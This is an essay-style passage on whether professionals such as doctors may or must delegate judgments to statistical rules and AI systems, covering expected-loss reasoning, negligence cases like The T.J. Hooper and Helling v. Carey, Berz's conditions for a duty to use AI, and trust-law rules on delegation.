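Many professionals say that they use both statistics and judgment, and would rather not choose between them. Grove and Meehl accept this as a description of research, where clinicians can suggest facts that improve a formula and statistics can correct clinicians' habits. But using both does not resolve a case in which the two methods disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school, and the dean's committee predicts from the same file that the applicant will do badly, the school cannot act on both predictions.

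The school therefore needs a policy for disagreements. If either the committee or the equation always prevails, the other has no effect on decisions. The school could average the two predictions, or let the committee prevail only when it has a particular kind of reason. Each of these is a new method, which may do better or worse than the equation alone, so Dawes holds that professionals should change a rule only systematically and should test the changed rule as they tested the original. A doctor has more options than a dean, and can often order another test before deciding. Doing so is also a policy for disagreements, and the hospital can count how often it helps.

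In the earlier article *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, Dawes rejected even the compromise of using a rule to educate one's intuition, at least in psychology. He argued that professionals should use a well-validated rule if it is better than professional judgment at the task, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction".

A professional can leave the prediction to a rule and still examine the client. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, took up a neglected part of Meehl's book and argued that clinicians supply information that no table of frequencies contains, but that a fixed rule should combine it. In the first of their two supporting studies, prediction models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regression models. In the second, people's overall predictions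 were less accurate than those of a rule that mechanically combined their smaller judgments.

An older experiment by Goldberg supports the same conclusion. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built an equation to imitate each psychologist's judgments. Bishop and Trout report in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* that 26 of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, while Grove and Meehl report that all 29 were. Grove and Meehl attribute this to people applying their own standards inconsistently, whereas an equation always gives the same answer for the same scores. Bishop and Trout doubt that this fully explains the result, because equations with randomly chosen weights also beat experts, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

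If a rule only combines observations, a psychiatrist still interviews the patient, notices that she speaks slowly and rates how severe this is. The patient has had a professional's attention, even though the psychiatrist did not make the final prediction. The clinic's scan reader, however, extracts its own information from the image. Studies in which a rule combined human observations do not test how well a system observes, so the clinic has to rely on trials of scan readers themselves.

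### Disagreements between human and machine experts

In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr develop the argument as it applies to machines that do a whole expert task. Their example is Watson, an IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and that IBM later adapted to help doctors choose cancer drugs. They call a machine an expert robot if there is strong evidence that it consistently gets better results, on average, than the average human expert on a well-defined set of expert tasks.

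They then appeal to evidence-based practice, the principle that professionals should act on the best available research. A pharmacist recommends acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a high fever because the evidence favours it over less effective drugs. Millar and Kerr argue that evidence that a robot gets better results than human experts is likewise a reason to let the robot decide, and they call this the "normative pull" of evidence. They conclude that expert robots should have the authority to make decisions, not merely advise the people who make them.

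This reasoning has a gap. Under the standard definition of evidence-based medicine, which Millar and Kerr quote, doctors should combine research with their own clinical expertise. To argue from this definition for the robot's authority, Millar and Kerr have to show that the doctor's expertise adds nothing once the robot has given its answer. They try to show this using emergencies in which the robot and a human expert disagree and nobody has time to examine the reasons on either side. They see little difficulty in disagreements where there is time to examine those reasons.

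Suppose first that the robot is right. If the doctor follows it, the patient recovers, and the doctor can explain the decision by citing the robot's record. If the doctor overrides it, the patient suffers, and the doctor has no comparable explanation. The doctor might reply that the evidence against the robot's answer seemed clear at the time, but Millar and Kerr answer that experts who disagree usually each think the evidence is clearly on their side.

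Now suppose that the robot is wrong and the doctor is right. If the doctor follows the robot, the patient suffers, but the doctor can still justify the decision by the robot's record, just as a doctor can justify prescribing the best drug even if it fails. If the doctor overrides the robot, the patient recovers. Millar and Kerr attribute this success to moral luck, in which people earn praise or blame for something they did not control. Before the outcome is known, a doctor who will turn out to be right has no better grounds for overriding the robot than one who will turn out to be wrong, because the evidence suggests that the robot's judgment is usually better. So the patient's recovery does not show that the override was justified.

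Negligence law also judges a decision by what the professional knew at the time, as the anaesthetists' case from 1954 showed. But Millar and Kerr's claim covers fewer overrides than it seems to. They set aside plain errors, such as Watson's quiz answer placing Toronto in the United States, although they warn that such errors can be hard to recognise in the moment. They also assume that the doctor has no evidence except the robot's general record. If a hospital had counted its overrides and found that doctors who overrode the robot for a particular reason were usually right, that finding would be evidence for the next override made for the same reason.

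Millar and Kerr admit that their argument leads to a paradox. A hospital that delegates to a robot out of respect for evidence may then have no evidence to offer about why the robot gave a particular answer. When a human doctor's diagnosis harms a patient, the doctor explains the reasoning, other experts testify on whether it was sound, and a judge decides. Perhaps nobody, including the engineers who built the robot, can explain its reasoning in the same way. The hospital can cite only the robot's track record, while the patient can point to a human expert whose advice would have prevented the harm. Millar and Kerr write that one of them is deeply sympathetic to preferring human intuition in such cases. They concede that this sympathy does not help much in deciding who is liable, especially if the robot is right nine times out of ten and the human seven.

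The paradox is less damaging if one separates the choice of method from the particular answer. The hospital can fully explain why it chose the robot, and the weak conclusion requires only that this choice was careful. Bishop and Trout add that human judgment is no easier to explain. Psychologists do not agree on how people make complex social judgments, so replacing a person with a rule may only replace one mystery with another that has "a better track record". Still, a doctor can at least answer questions about what they noticed and ruled out. Whether a hospital owes its patients such answers depends on what the duty includes.

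### From accuracy to expected loss

Meehl and Dawes wrote mostly about accuracy, while Millar and Kerr wrote about desirable outcomes. The difference matters because a more accurate procedure can leave clients worse off. Suppose a professional and a system each assess the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Professional | System |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 180 | 60 |
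| Total errors | 200 | 120 |
| Patients correctly assessed | 80% | 88% |
| Total loss, if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1 | 380 | 660 |

The system makes 80 fewer errors than the professional, but it makes 40 more misses, which are the more serious kind. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the professional's errors cause patients (20 × 10) + 180 = 380 units of harm, and the system's cause (60 × 10) + 60 = 660. Delegating to the system would therefore raise accuracy by eight percentage points but increase harm by almost three-quarters.

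Whether the professional or the system is better for patients depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is c times as bad, the total harm is 20c + 180 for the professional and 60c + 60 for the system. These are equal when c is 3, so the system is better below that value and the professional is better above it. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which sets c at 1. By that standard, a clinic could beat both by telling every patient that they are healthy, which would be correct for 90% of them and would miss everyone who was ill.

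Premise 3 should therefore be that the automated procedure has a lower expected loss than the professional on cases of this kind. Expected loss is the sum of the harm from each possible error multiplied by its probability. In the example, it is 0.38 units per patient for the professional and 0.66 for the system. Premise 2 must also change, because a record of accuracy is good evidence of how well a method serves clients only if the errors are about equally harmful. Most of the older research does not meet this condition. Grove's meta-analysis compared methods by their hit rates, correlations and similar statistics, so a result favouring the formula does not show that its errors did less harm.

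The system in the example may have the wrong threshold for flagging patients, so the example does not show that the practice should keep the professional. If the system estimates each patient's probability of illness, p, then leaving a patient unflagged has an expected loss of 10p and flagging the patient has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging is therefore better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A system that aims to make as few errors as possible flags only patients whose probability is above 50%. With a lower threshold, the same system might miss 15 patients and wrongly flag 200. It would then be right about only 78.5% of patients, but the total loss would be 350, less than the professional's.

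The harm of a miss relative to a false alarm may differ from one patient to another. Schwab (2006), in *Improving Clinical Decision Making by Excising the Physician's Judgment*, defends a table that estimates the probability that a patient's prostate cancer has spread, but notes that doctors will view the same probability differently for a man of 70 and a man of 45. A clinic also has costs, such as staff time for recalls and compensation for missed cancers. If it set the threshold to minimise these costs, it might do very well by that measure without serving its patients' interests.

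### Objections to the premises

Critics dispute each premise even when the argument uses expected loss in place of accuracy. Some reject premise 1 because they think a professional also owes clients an explanation, or the attention of a human being. On their view, a professional could get the best possible results for a client and still fail to fulfil part of the duty.

Premise 2 holds that a track record is the best evidence of how well a method serves the client. One objection is that the record describes a group and the client is one person. Meehl accepted another limit, that people know without statistics that a wine glass dropped on a tile floor will shatter. Similarly, if a fault in a clinic's scanner blurs every image, a radiologist who sees the blur has better evidence about today's readings than the system's past results provide. Recht's conditions also apply, since a track record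 requires a small set of outcomes that someone can count and score. A family lawyer deciding how hard to press a custody dispute may have no track record to consult.

*Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* challenges premise 3 by arguing that medicine depends on implicit knowledge, which doctors acquire only through years of experience and cannot reduce to rules. It also cites research on "fast and frugal" heuristics (rules of thumb that use only a few facts) as evidence that statistical techniques are not always better than doctors' judgment.

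Doctors probably do have implicit knowledge that they cannot put into words. But if it improves their decisions, researchers should see the improvement when they compare doctors' results with a formula's, and only 8 of Grove's 136 studies favoured the clinicians. The research on heuristics is also weak support for clinical expertise, because once someone writes down a rule of thumb, a clerk or a computer can apply it. Millar and Kerr suggest that Watson's skill also includes a weak form of implicit knowledge, because its programmers could not predict its answers from its code.

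A more practical objection to premise 3 is that many decisions have no tested procedure. Grove and Meehl agree that professionals cannot use what they do not have. Dawes thought this gap was often easy to fill, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* discusses formulas whose weights have not been fitted to the data. Bishop and Trout describe one that measures marital happiness as the number of times a couple make love minus the number of times they fight. Among 42 couples who kept a record, only 2 of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did. The study was small, and the formula describes how couples feel now, so a marriage counsellor could not use it to decide which couples to advise to separate. Still, it suggests that a professional who has no formula could sometimes make one in an afternoon, though testing it would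 take longer.

### When refusing to delegate would be a breach

If the revised premises hold, they support the weak conclusion that delegation *can* satisfy the duty. A professional who chooses a procedure because it has a lower expected loss for clients like theirs has chosen carefully. The conclusion is no stronger because the professional can still use the procedure carelessly, for example by giving it poor images or ignoring signs that it has stopped working.

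The strong conclusion also needs the premise that reasonable care means using the available method with the lowest expected loss, unless the professional has a good reason not to. *Bolam* is an obstacle to this premise in law, because the jury there did not have to decide which treatment was better. The premise is more plausible as an ethical claim, but much depends on what counts as a good reason. A professional might have one if the difference between the methods is too small to matter, if the better method costs more than the client can pay, or if the procedure did well on clients quite unlike the professional's own. A client who understands the odds may also ask for a human judgment, and respecting that choice does not treat the client as a means to anything.

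Professionals are also likely to claim that they are better than average. Grove and Meehl call this "considerable professional narcissism" unless the professional has kept a record. They imagine 20 studies of five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. They then ask what would entitle an untested clinician to claim to be one of those few. Premise 3 is false for a radiologist whose audited readings do less harm than the system's, so that radiologist has no duty to delegate.

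Sometimes none of these reasons applies, because the procedure has a much lower expected loss, someone has tested it on similar clients, it is affordable, and the client does not object. A professional who still refuses to use it exposes clients to avoidable harm, and I can see no good ethical defence of that.

 

The same premise rules out some delegation. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a practice that handed its assessments to the system without changing the threshold would raise its patients' total loss from 380 to 660. If care means choosing the method with the lowest expected loss, that would be a breach of duty, even though the system is right more often than the professional.

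## When the law permits or requires a professional to use a better system

A professional who refuses to use a much better system may be acting unethically without being negligent. Courts compare professionals with competent colleagues, and as long as few of them use the system, refusing it looks normal. Early adopters risk liability, because a patient harmed by the system can point out that most doctors would have done something else. As Berz notes, a standard of care based only on custom could therefore hold back technology that helps patients on average. Judges have reduced this risk by refusing to treat common practice as a complete defence, most famously in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without working radios.

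### How far common practice protects a defendant

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, but a gale rose the next day, and one barge from each tow later sank off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater after the morning forecast. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios, which they owned personally, did not work.

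In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held tugs liable for lacking working radios even though only one tug line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could not easily manoeuvre out of trouble. The court also had good evidence that radios would have made a difference, since the master of the *Montrose* said he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like that evening's.

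Hand's decision was narrower than his language. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so tug owners had no settled custom, and the court only had to decide that the more careful owners were right. By the same reasoning, a patient who sued a hospital for not using an AI system would have a much better case if other hospitals already used it.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington applied Hand's principle to medicine. Barbara Helling had been seeing her ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses, but they first measured her eye pressure in October 1968. By then glaucoma had destroyed her peripheral vision and most of her central vision, and one of the doctors thought she had probably had it for at least ten years. The doctors won at trial, where experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under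 40. The Supreme Court quoted Hand, reversed the verdict and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving only damages for a new trial. This went further than Hand's decision, because some tug owners had already used radios, while Helling's doctors had followed the practice of their whole profession.

The court stressed that the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and that it involved no judgment. A diagnostic AI system may be cheap to run, but someone often has to interpret its output, and its false alarms lead to further tests. The majority in *Helling* did not discuss false alarms. With one case in 25,000 patients, a test that wrongly flagged even 1% of healthy people (an invented figure) would send about 250 for further tests for each case it found. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every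 precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred to hold them liable without fault, because he thought an innocent patient should not bear the loss.

English courts have been more cautious, but they too have found a doctor negligent for not using available technology. In October 1984 Ian Marriott fell downstairs, hit his head and lost consciousness. The hospital discharged him the next day, though he was unsteady and looked very ill. About a week later he still had severe headaches, and his general practitioner, Dr Patel, visited him at home. Dr Patel found nothing abnormal in some neurological tests, recommended painkillers and told Mrs Marriott to call again if her husband got worse. Four days later Marriott collapsed from bleeding inside his skull, which left him severely disabled.

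At the trial, one expert testified that a responsible body of general practitioners would have left Marriott at home, and another that Dr Patel should have sent him back to hospital. The judge found Dr Patel negligent. In *Marriott v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal dismissed Dr Patel's appeal, holding that *Bolitho* entitled the judge to reject the expert opinion in his favour. *Expert witness*, a summary of the case by the law firm CMS, explains that Dr Patel's tests could not rule out a bleed, while the hospital had equipment that would have found one. Berz takes the case to show that even a small chance of very serious harm can make it indefensible not to refer a patient for tests.

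Common practice therefore remains a defence in England unless it fails the *Bolitho* test. The judge also had less professional consensus to override than the court in *Helling*, because according to CMS the experts had described two individual approaches, not an established body of opinion. The test is still in use, and *Three lessons from ex-footballer's successful clinical negligence claim* (Talalay, 2026) gives "always remember *Bolitho*" as the first lesson of a High Court judgment from December 2025.

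### Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents

Saying that courts have the last word does not explain how they should decide which precautions a professional owes. Judge Hand offered a method in a later case about a barge. As Casebriefs' *United States v Carroll Towing Co* tells it, a towing company accidentally set the barge adrift in January 1944, while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore, and it sank. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss if the harm happens (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

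B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the reduction in the probability of harm. In an invented example, a clinic sees 10,000 patients a year and is considering a diagnostic system. The system would prevent two serious missed diagnoses a year, after subtracting any it caused, and each would have caused the patient harm valued at £100,000. P is then 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002, and P × L is £20 per patient. The burden is £12 per patient, made up of a £5 fee, £4 of staff time and £3 for following up extra false alarms. Since £12 is less than £20, the clinic should use the system.

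The answer changes if the system would prevent only one missed diagnosis a year among this clinic's patients. P × L then falls to £10, less than the burden, and the clinic can reasonably do without the system. The decision therefore depends on one patient in 10,000, and the clinic could not estimate the rate that precisely from one year of its own results.

Hand's formula is not part of English law. Berz describes it as a heuristic that makes explicit the weighing English judges already do without mathematics. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, how burdensome the precaution would be, and how useful the defendant's activity is to society. In professional cases they mostly leave this weighing to the profession, under *Bolam*, and check under *Bolitho* that someone has done it. Berz objects that reliable figures are scarce and that a total can hide who bears the risk. A system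 could pass Hand's test by helping most patients while misdiagnosing more people with rare conditions, or more members of a racial minority underrepresented in its training data.

Berz also argues that the economic approach "stalls" when nobody can see how an AI system works, because the law cannot require something that nobody can meaningfully evaluate. This claim is too strong. A clinic can count the diagnoses a system misses without knowing how it works, and it may not need an exact figure. In the example, the system is worth its cost if it prevents more than 1.2 missed diagnoses a year. If trials at several similar clinics had all found that it prevented at least three, uncertainty about the true number would be a poor reason not to use it. Berz's argument is more convincing for unusual patients, since a trial may include too few of them to give a reliable rate.

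### The prediction that courts will require superior systems

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that American courts would soon treat a machine's diagnosis as the standard of care once machines were demonstrably better than doctors. Hospitals that relied on human diagnosis would then risk liability for each mistake the machine would have avoided. They did not welcome all the consequences of this change. Their prediction concerns legal incentives, unlike the ethical argument for letting expert robots decide, which Kerr had also co-written.

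They relied partly on the decline of custom as a defence. By 2000, a dozen states had expressly stopped deferring to medical custom, and nine more had begun to describe the standard in terms of a reasonable physician. They also pointed out how quickly courts had come to expect doctors to use earlier inventions. In 1910 a court in Washington State declined to treat a doctor's failure to use an X-ray as clear negligence, after testimony that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a negligence claim.

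Froomkin and colleagues expected AI to spread faster still. A hospital has to house an MRI scanner, which may cost $3 million, but it can send images to diagnostic software that runs somewhere else. Hospitals can share the cost of developing the software, so the price per patient may be low. Doctors would therefore find it harder to cite expense as a reason for not using AI than for not using most new equipment. Doctors who simply disliked the technology could not defend themselves by calling their view a minority school of thought.

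The paper defines superiority strictly. A superior system must produce fewer false alarms or fewer misses without producing more of the other. This rules out a system that makes fewer mistakes in total but misses more sick patients, but it also rules out many real systems. For example, a system that catches more cancers than radiologists do but wrongly flags slightly more healthy women is not superior in this sense, though the paper acknowledges that a court might still prefer it.

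Courts can also require a technology too early. Early studies of electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these predictions, but patients continued to win malpractice verdicts on the grounds that doctors should have used it. If courts required an AI system on the strength of early trials, doctors might find it legally risky to stop using it even after better evidence contradicted those trials.

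The paper's main concern is what would happen if machines became good enough to diagnose without doctors. At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, so courts would expect hospitals to use both. If the machine alone later became as good as the pair, the law would no longer require a doctor, and hospitals would stop paying for one. Fewer people would then train as diagnosticians. But the systems of the time learned mainly from images that experts had labelled, and a new kind of scanner would need new labels. If most recorded diagnoses came from machines, later machines would learn from earlier ones, and an error they all made might go unnoticed because no doctor was giving a different diagnosis. The paper calls this a diagnostic monoculture and argues that it would be worse if machines also chose the treatments.

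The danger is more serious if nobody checks the diagnoses against what later happens to patients. According to the paper, databases linking scans to later outcomes were uncommon. Breast-screening programmes collect such data by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between routine screenings after a clear result. These counts can reveal a missed cancer whether a person or a machine read the scan. The danger is also greater when a diagnosis changes the outcome that would have tested it. If a machine wrongly diagnoses cancer and the patient receives chemotherapy, doctors may credit the treatment when no cancer appears.

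Froomkin and colleagues considered several changes to the law. They rejected a rule that failing to use AI is never malpractice, because it would remove an incentive to give patients better care. They also considered a narrower rule under which doctors would have to consult the system but would be liable for overruling it only if they were grossly negligent, but objected that doctors would then overrule correct diagnoses too often. They preferred to define the standard of care as the system plus meaningful review by a doctor, and to judge each override in the ordinary way. They left the courts to decide what counts as meaningful review.

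The paper admits that its proposal would be expensive and has "more than enough of a whiff of the Luddite". The proposal would also put today's patients at risk for the sake of later ones. The paper assumes a future in which a doctor's involvement may make a correct diagnosis less likely, and a patient harmed by a mistaken override would gain nothing from better training data. A health service could reduce this risk by paying a small group of experts to audit the machines and label new images, without making every patient's diagnosis depend on a doctor's review. The paper treats this idea as attractive but says it would probably be hard to decide how large the group should be.

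### Berz's conditions for a duty to use AI

Berz thinks that superior performance alone creates no duty to use a system or to follow its answers. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in the case, and good results on test data may not carry over to a hospital. Berz cites Pias and colleagues (2025), who found that widely used types of hospital model failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Adopting a system is also a burden, since the National Health Service (NHS) lists 29 compliance steps, 20 of them required by law.

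Berz argues that a patient must show that the system's superiority was decisive for the particular doctor and patient. That requirement fits awkwardly with the objective standard of care and belongs more naturally to causation, where the patient must prove that using the system would probably have prevented the harm. A court could find that any competent clinic would have used a system and still reject the claim because this clinic's expert would have done just as well without it.

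Before there can be a duty to use a system, Berz requires three things:

- A regulator has approved it. In Britain this usually means a CE or UKCA mark, which shows that a device meets safety and technical requirements.
- An authoritative body has endorsed it. The main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses clinical effectiveness and cost for the NHS.
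- Doctors can find out before using it what it is for, what data its developers used and where it performs poorly.

Approval makes it lawful to use the system but does not require anyone to use it. When all three conditions hold, Berz would expect doctors to use the system or explain why they did not. A doctor might explain that the system was unavailable, that the patient differed from those it was designed for, or that the patient had refused after hearing the facts. Unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough. English judges already treat clinical guidelines similarly. A doctor who departs from one is not automatically negligent but is expected to explain why.

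This approach spares individual doctors from having to audit neural networks themselves, which few could do. But it makes the duty depend on how quickly an official body works. If NICE took three years to assess a system that was already saving lives elsewhere, a hospital that ignored the system in the meantime would not be liable for doing so. *The T.J. Hooper* gives a reason to doubt that the duty should depend on official endorsement, since Hand did not ask whether a maritime authority had endorsed radios. Berz does allow professional custom to replace formal endorsement once doctors generally accept a system.

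The conditions are also harder to apply outside medicine. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024), an earlier version of Berz's argument, mentions lawyers who use software to predict litigation risk and investment advisers who use financial analysis tools. Neither profession has a body like NICE that routinely tests such products. A duty to use these tools would probably have to come from custom or the professions' regulators, which could take much longer.

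A doctor who is already using a system has a duty to follow a particular answer only if the system is suitable for the patient and the doctor can understand "in clinically relevant terms" why it gave that answer. Berz does not ask for a full account of the computation. If a system reports a 0.72 risk of malignancy, for instance, its display could also show that the lesion's size and growth drove the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Without such information, doctors keep their discretion, provided they use it reasonably and can explain what they did.

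Following the system can also breach the duty of care. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. The doctor might still be negligent if the instructions warned against using it for such a patient, if nobody had validated it for similar patients, or if the symptoms pointed to a tumour. If the stakes are high and the tool's result is unexplained, Berz thinks the doctor may have to check it by conventional means. The doctor can rely on an unexplained result if an examination or laboratory test supports it.

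These rules would do little to protect the breast-screening clinic that left its clear scans unread. Berz considers it riskier to rely on systems that mainly save time than on systems that improve diagnosis. Software that sorts scans may save time, but in Berz's view clinicians remain responsible for what it misses. The clinic would therefore need evidence that leaving those scans unread was safe for patients.

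### Whether interpretability protects patients

The interpretability condition could leave patients worse off. Even if a regulator and NICE had approved a system that saved lives in large trials, Berz would impose no duty on doctors to follow an answer they could not interpret.

In some cases, an explanation would protect patients. Froomkin and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The network rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had usually survived because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The network's accuracy score would not have exposed the problem, because few patients with asthma had died in the records. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk would have known to distrust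 the prediction.

But an explanation can also mislead. Some of the tools Berz recommends fit a simpler model to the system's behaviour around one case, and that model may not capture what the system actually did. Berz accepts that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm doctors. Explanations also do not correct every mistake doctors make about probabilities. In one of Berz's examples, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, it flags 90 with cancer and 891 without, so a flagged woman has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. A doctor who assumes the chance is 90% needs to know how often flags are right, and a heat map showing which part of the image influenced the system would not provide that information.

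Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Berz answers that doctors can rely on drug trials that met clear standards, whereas the standards for AI are underdeveloped. That is a good reason to demand better trials of AI, but not to require interpretability as well. If a system had passed trials as rigorous as those for a new drug, it would be hard to defend a doctor who disregarded it only because it gave no reasons.

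The condition is most useful if it means that doctors can tell when a system is likely to be wrong about a particular patient. Warnings about unusual patients and known weaknesses help them do this, even if nobody can explain the answer itself. But the condition excuses avoidable errors if it lets doctors disregard a well-tested alarm because it came without reasons. In *Marriott*, Dr Patel did not know that his patient was bleeding, but he could not rule it out, and a hospital could. A doctor who receives an unexplained warning of a serious disease is in a similar position. The doctor need not accept the warning, but should at least order a test if one is available and safe. An unexplained all-clear deserves less weight if the patient's symptoms suggest otherwise.

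### Whether standard care is still the safer course

In 2019, the year of Froomkin and colleagues' article, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen gave doctors a more cautious account of the law in the medical journal JAMA. They considered an AI system whose advice could be right or wrong, could agree or disagree with standard care, and could be followed or rejected by the doctor. This makes eight combinations. They thought that the doctor would probably be liable in only two of them:

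| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Give standard care (correct) | Rejects it | Harm, with likely liability |
| Give standard care (wrong) | Follows it | Harm, but no liability |
| Depart from standard care (correct) | Rejects it | Harm, but no liability |
| Depart from standard care (wrong) | Follows it | Harm, with likely liability |

In the other four combinations the patient comes to no harm. A doctor who gives standard care is therefore safe from liability whatever the system advises, even if following the system would have saved the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. Using it this way loses much of the benefit of a system that could improve on standard care. They expected the law to change as AI became part of standard care.

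Their reasoning still holds for an unusual recommendation from a system that no authoritative body has endorsed. A doctor who follows the recommendation and harms a patient has to justify departing from normal treatment, while a doctor who ignores it can point to what competent colleagues do. The reasoning is less reliable for established diagnostic tools. If competent hospitals routinely use a tool to read a certain type of scan, using it is standard care, and a doctor who reads the scan unaided departs from that standard. A doctor who follows normal practice could also lose under *Helling* or *Bolitho*.

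### The law in late 2026

No general duty to use or follow AI has emerged in England. Berz says that doctors have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and cites no judgment that found a doctor negligent for failing to use a diagnostic AI system. The lack of such judgments is weak evidence against Froomkin and colleagues' prediction, partly because medical claims take years to reach an appeal court. Marriott, for example, fell downstairs in 1984, and the Court of Appeal decided the claim in 1998.

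American lawyers mostly rely on older cases. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) predicts that courts will apply ordinary negligence principles to AI. Its main precedent is Colossus, a program with fixed rules that insurers adopted in the late 1990s and early 2000s to value injury claims. Courts and regulators looked at how insurers used the program, and the article concludes that its output counted as part of the insurer's own conduct. This helps people harmed by an organisation's use of software, but it does little for a patient whose hospital had none.

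The American Law Institute's new statement on medical malpractice would help that patient more, at least in states that adopt it. Because the statement does not tie the standard of care to custom, the patient could more easily argue that a whole specialty has been slow to adopt a proven system. But under the statement, a departure from a guideline does not establish a breach, whereas Berz would let English courts presume negligence if the departure was unexplained. An official recommendation to use an AI tool could therefore help a patient more in England than in the United States.

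The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In early 2026 it consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms, including when a professional might be liable for using AI and when for failing to use it. The taskforce's statements do not bind courts, but the High Court relied on an earlier one when it decided that a cryptoasset could be property.

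Official bodies have begun to recommend particular systems. Berz cites NICE's 2024 guidance on AI software that helps doctors make decisions about stroke. In January 2025 NICE also recommended four named tools for finding fractures on X-rays in urgent care, while researchers collect more evidence about them. NICE said that hospitals can use the tools, so a hospital may wait for the evidence without ignoring the guidance. A hospital that does use them has good support for its choice. But NICE recommended the tools only as an aid to health professionals who read the X-rays themselves, so the hospital could not cite the recommendation to defend having no professional read an X-ray.

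## What a professional may delegate and what stays with them

Professionals delegated whole judgments to other people long before the breast-screening clinic let software clear its scans. The most detailed legal rules on this kind of delegation come from the law of trusts.

A trustee manages property for beneficiaries. American courts used to expect trustees to make investment decisions themselves, which served beneficiaries badly when the trustee knew nothing about shares. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994 that most US states have adopted, lets trustees hire someone with that knowledge. Section 9 sets the conditions, which West Virginia adopted its own version of in *Delegation of investment and management functions*. A trustee may delegate functions that a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate in the circumstances. The trustee must take reasonable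 care in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who meets these conditions is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation.

When a trustee delegates investment decisions under section 9 of the US Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a court examines how the trustee hired and supervised the agent, not whether the trustee would have bought the same shares. Section 9 covers only investment and management. In England, the general power to delegate in the Trustee Act 2000 excludes decisions about whether and how to distribute the trust's assets. An English trustee can use that power to hire a manager to pick investments, but not to have someone else decide whether a beneficiary should get money for university.

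### Choosing, instructing and reviewing a system

The *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (Kansas Statutes, 2019) requires a trustee, before choosing an agent, to inquire into matters including the agent's experience, performance history, professional licensing and insurance against claims for mistakes.

The clinic can make most of these inquiries about software too. It can ask which scans the developer used to train and test the system, and how well the system did on patients like the clinic's own. Instead of checking for a licence, it can check that a regulator has approved the system for the intended use, since approval as an aid to radiologists does not cover reading scans without one. It can also ask whether the vendor has insurance for the system's mistakes. The clinic's trial on its own past scans tested only performance.

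Instructions to a fund manager cover what the manager may buy, how much risk to take and when to ask first. The clinic's instructions would be partly settings in the software and partly rules for its staff. It could send blurred images to a radiologist, and also scans from women with breast implants if the trial included few such women. It could also forbid the vendor to update the system without notice. Most importantly, it has to set the score above which a radiologist looks at the scan. West Virginia requires the terms of a delegation to be consistent with the purposes of the trust. By analogy, the clinic should choose the score to serve its patients, not just to reduce its radiologists' workload.

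Reviewing the system is difficult because missed cancers are rare. Suppose the system clears the scans of 9,000 women a year, eight of whom have cancer. If a radiologist rereads 500 of the cleared scans at random, the sample will contain an average of about 0.4 missed cancers (500 ÷ 9,000 × 8). The radiologist could easily find none even if the system were missing twice as many. The clinic would learn more by rereading the cleared scans with the highest scores and by checking the earlier scans of every woman who later develops cancer. It could also track the share of scans the system flags each week, because a sudden change could mean that a new scanner or a software update has affected the results.

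### What a human agent owes that software does not

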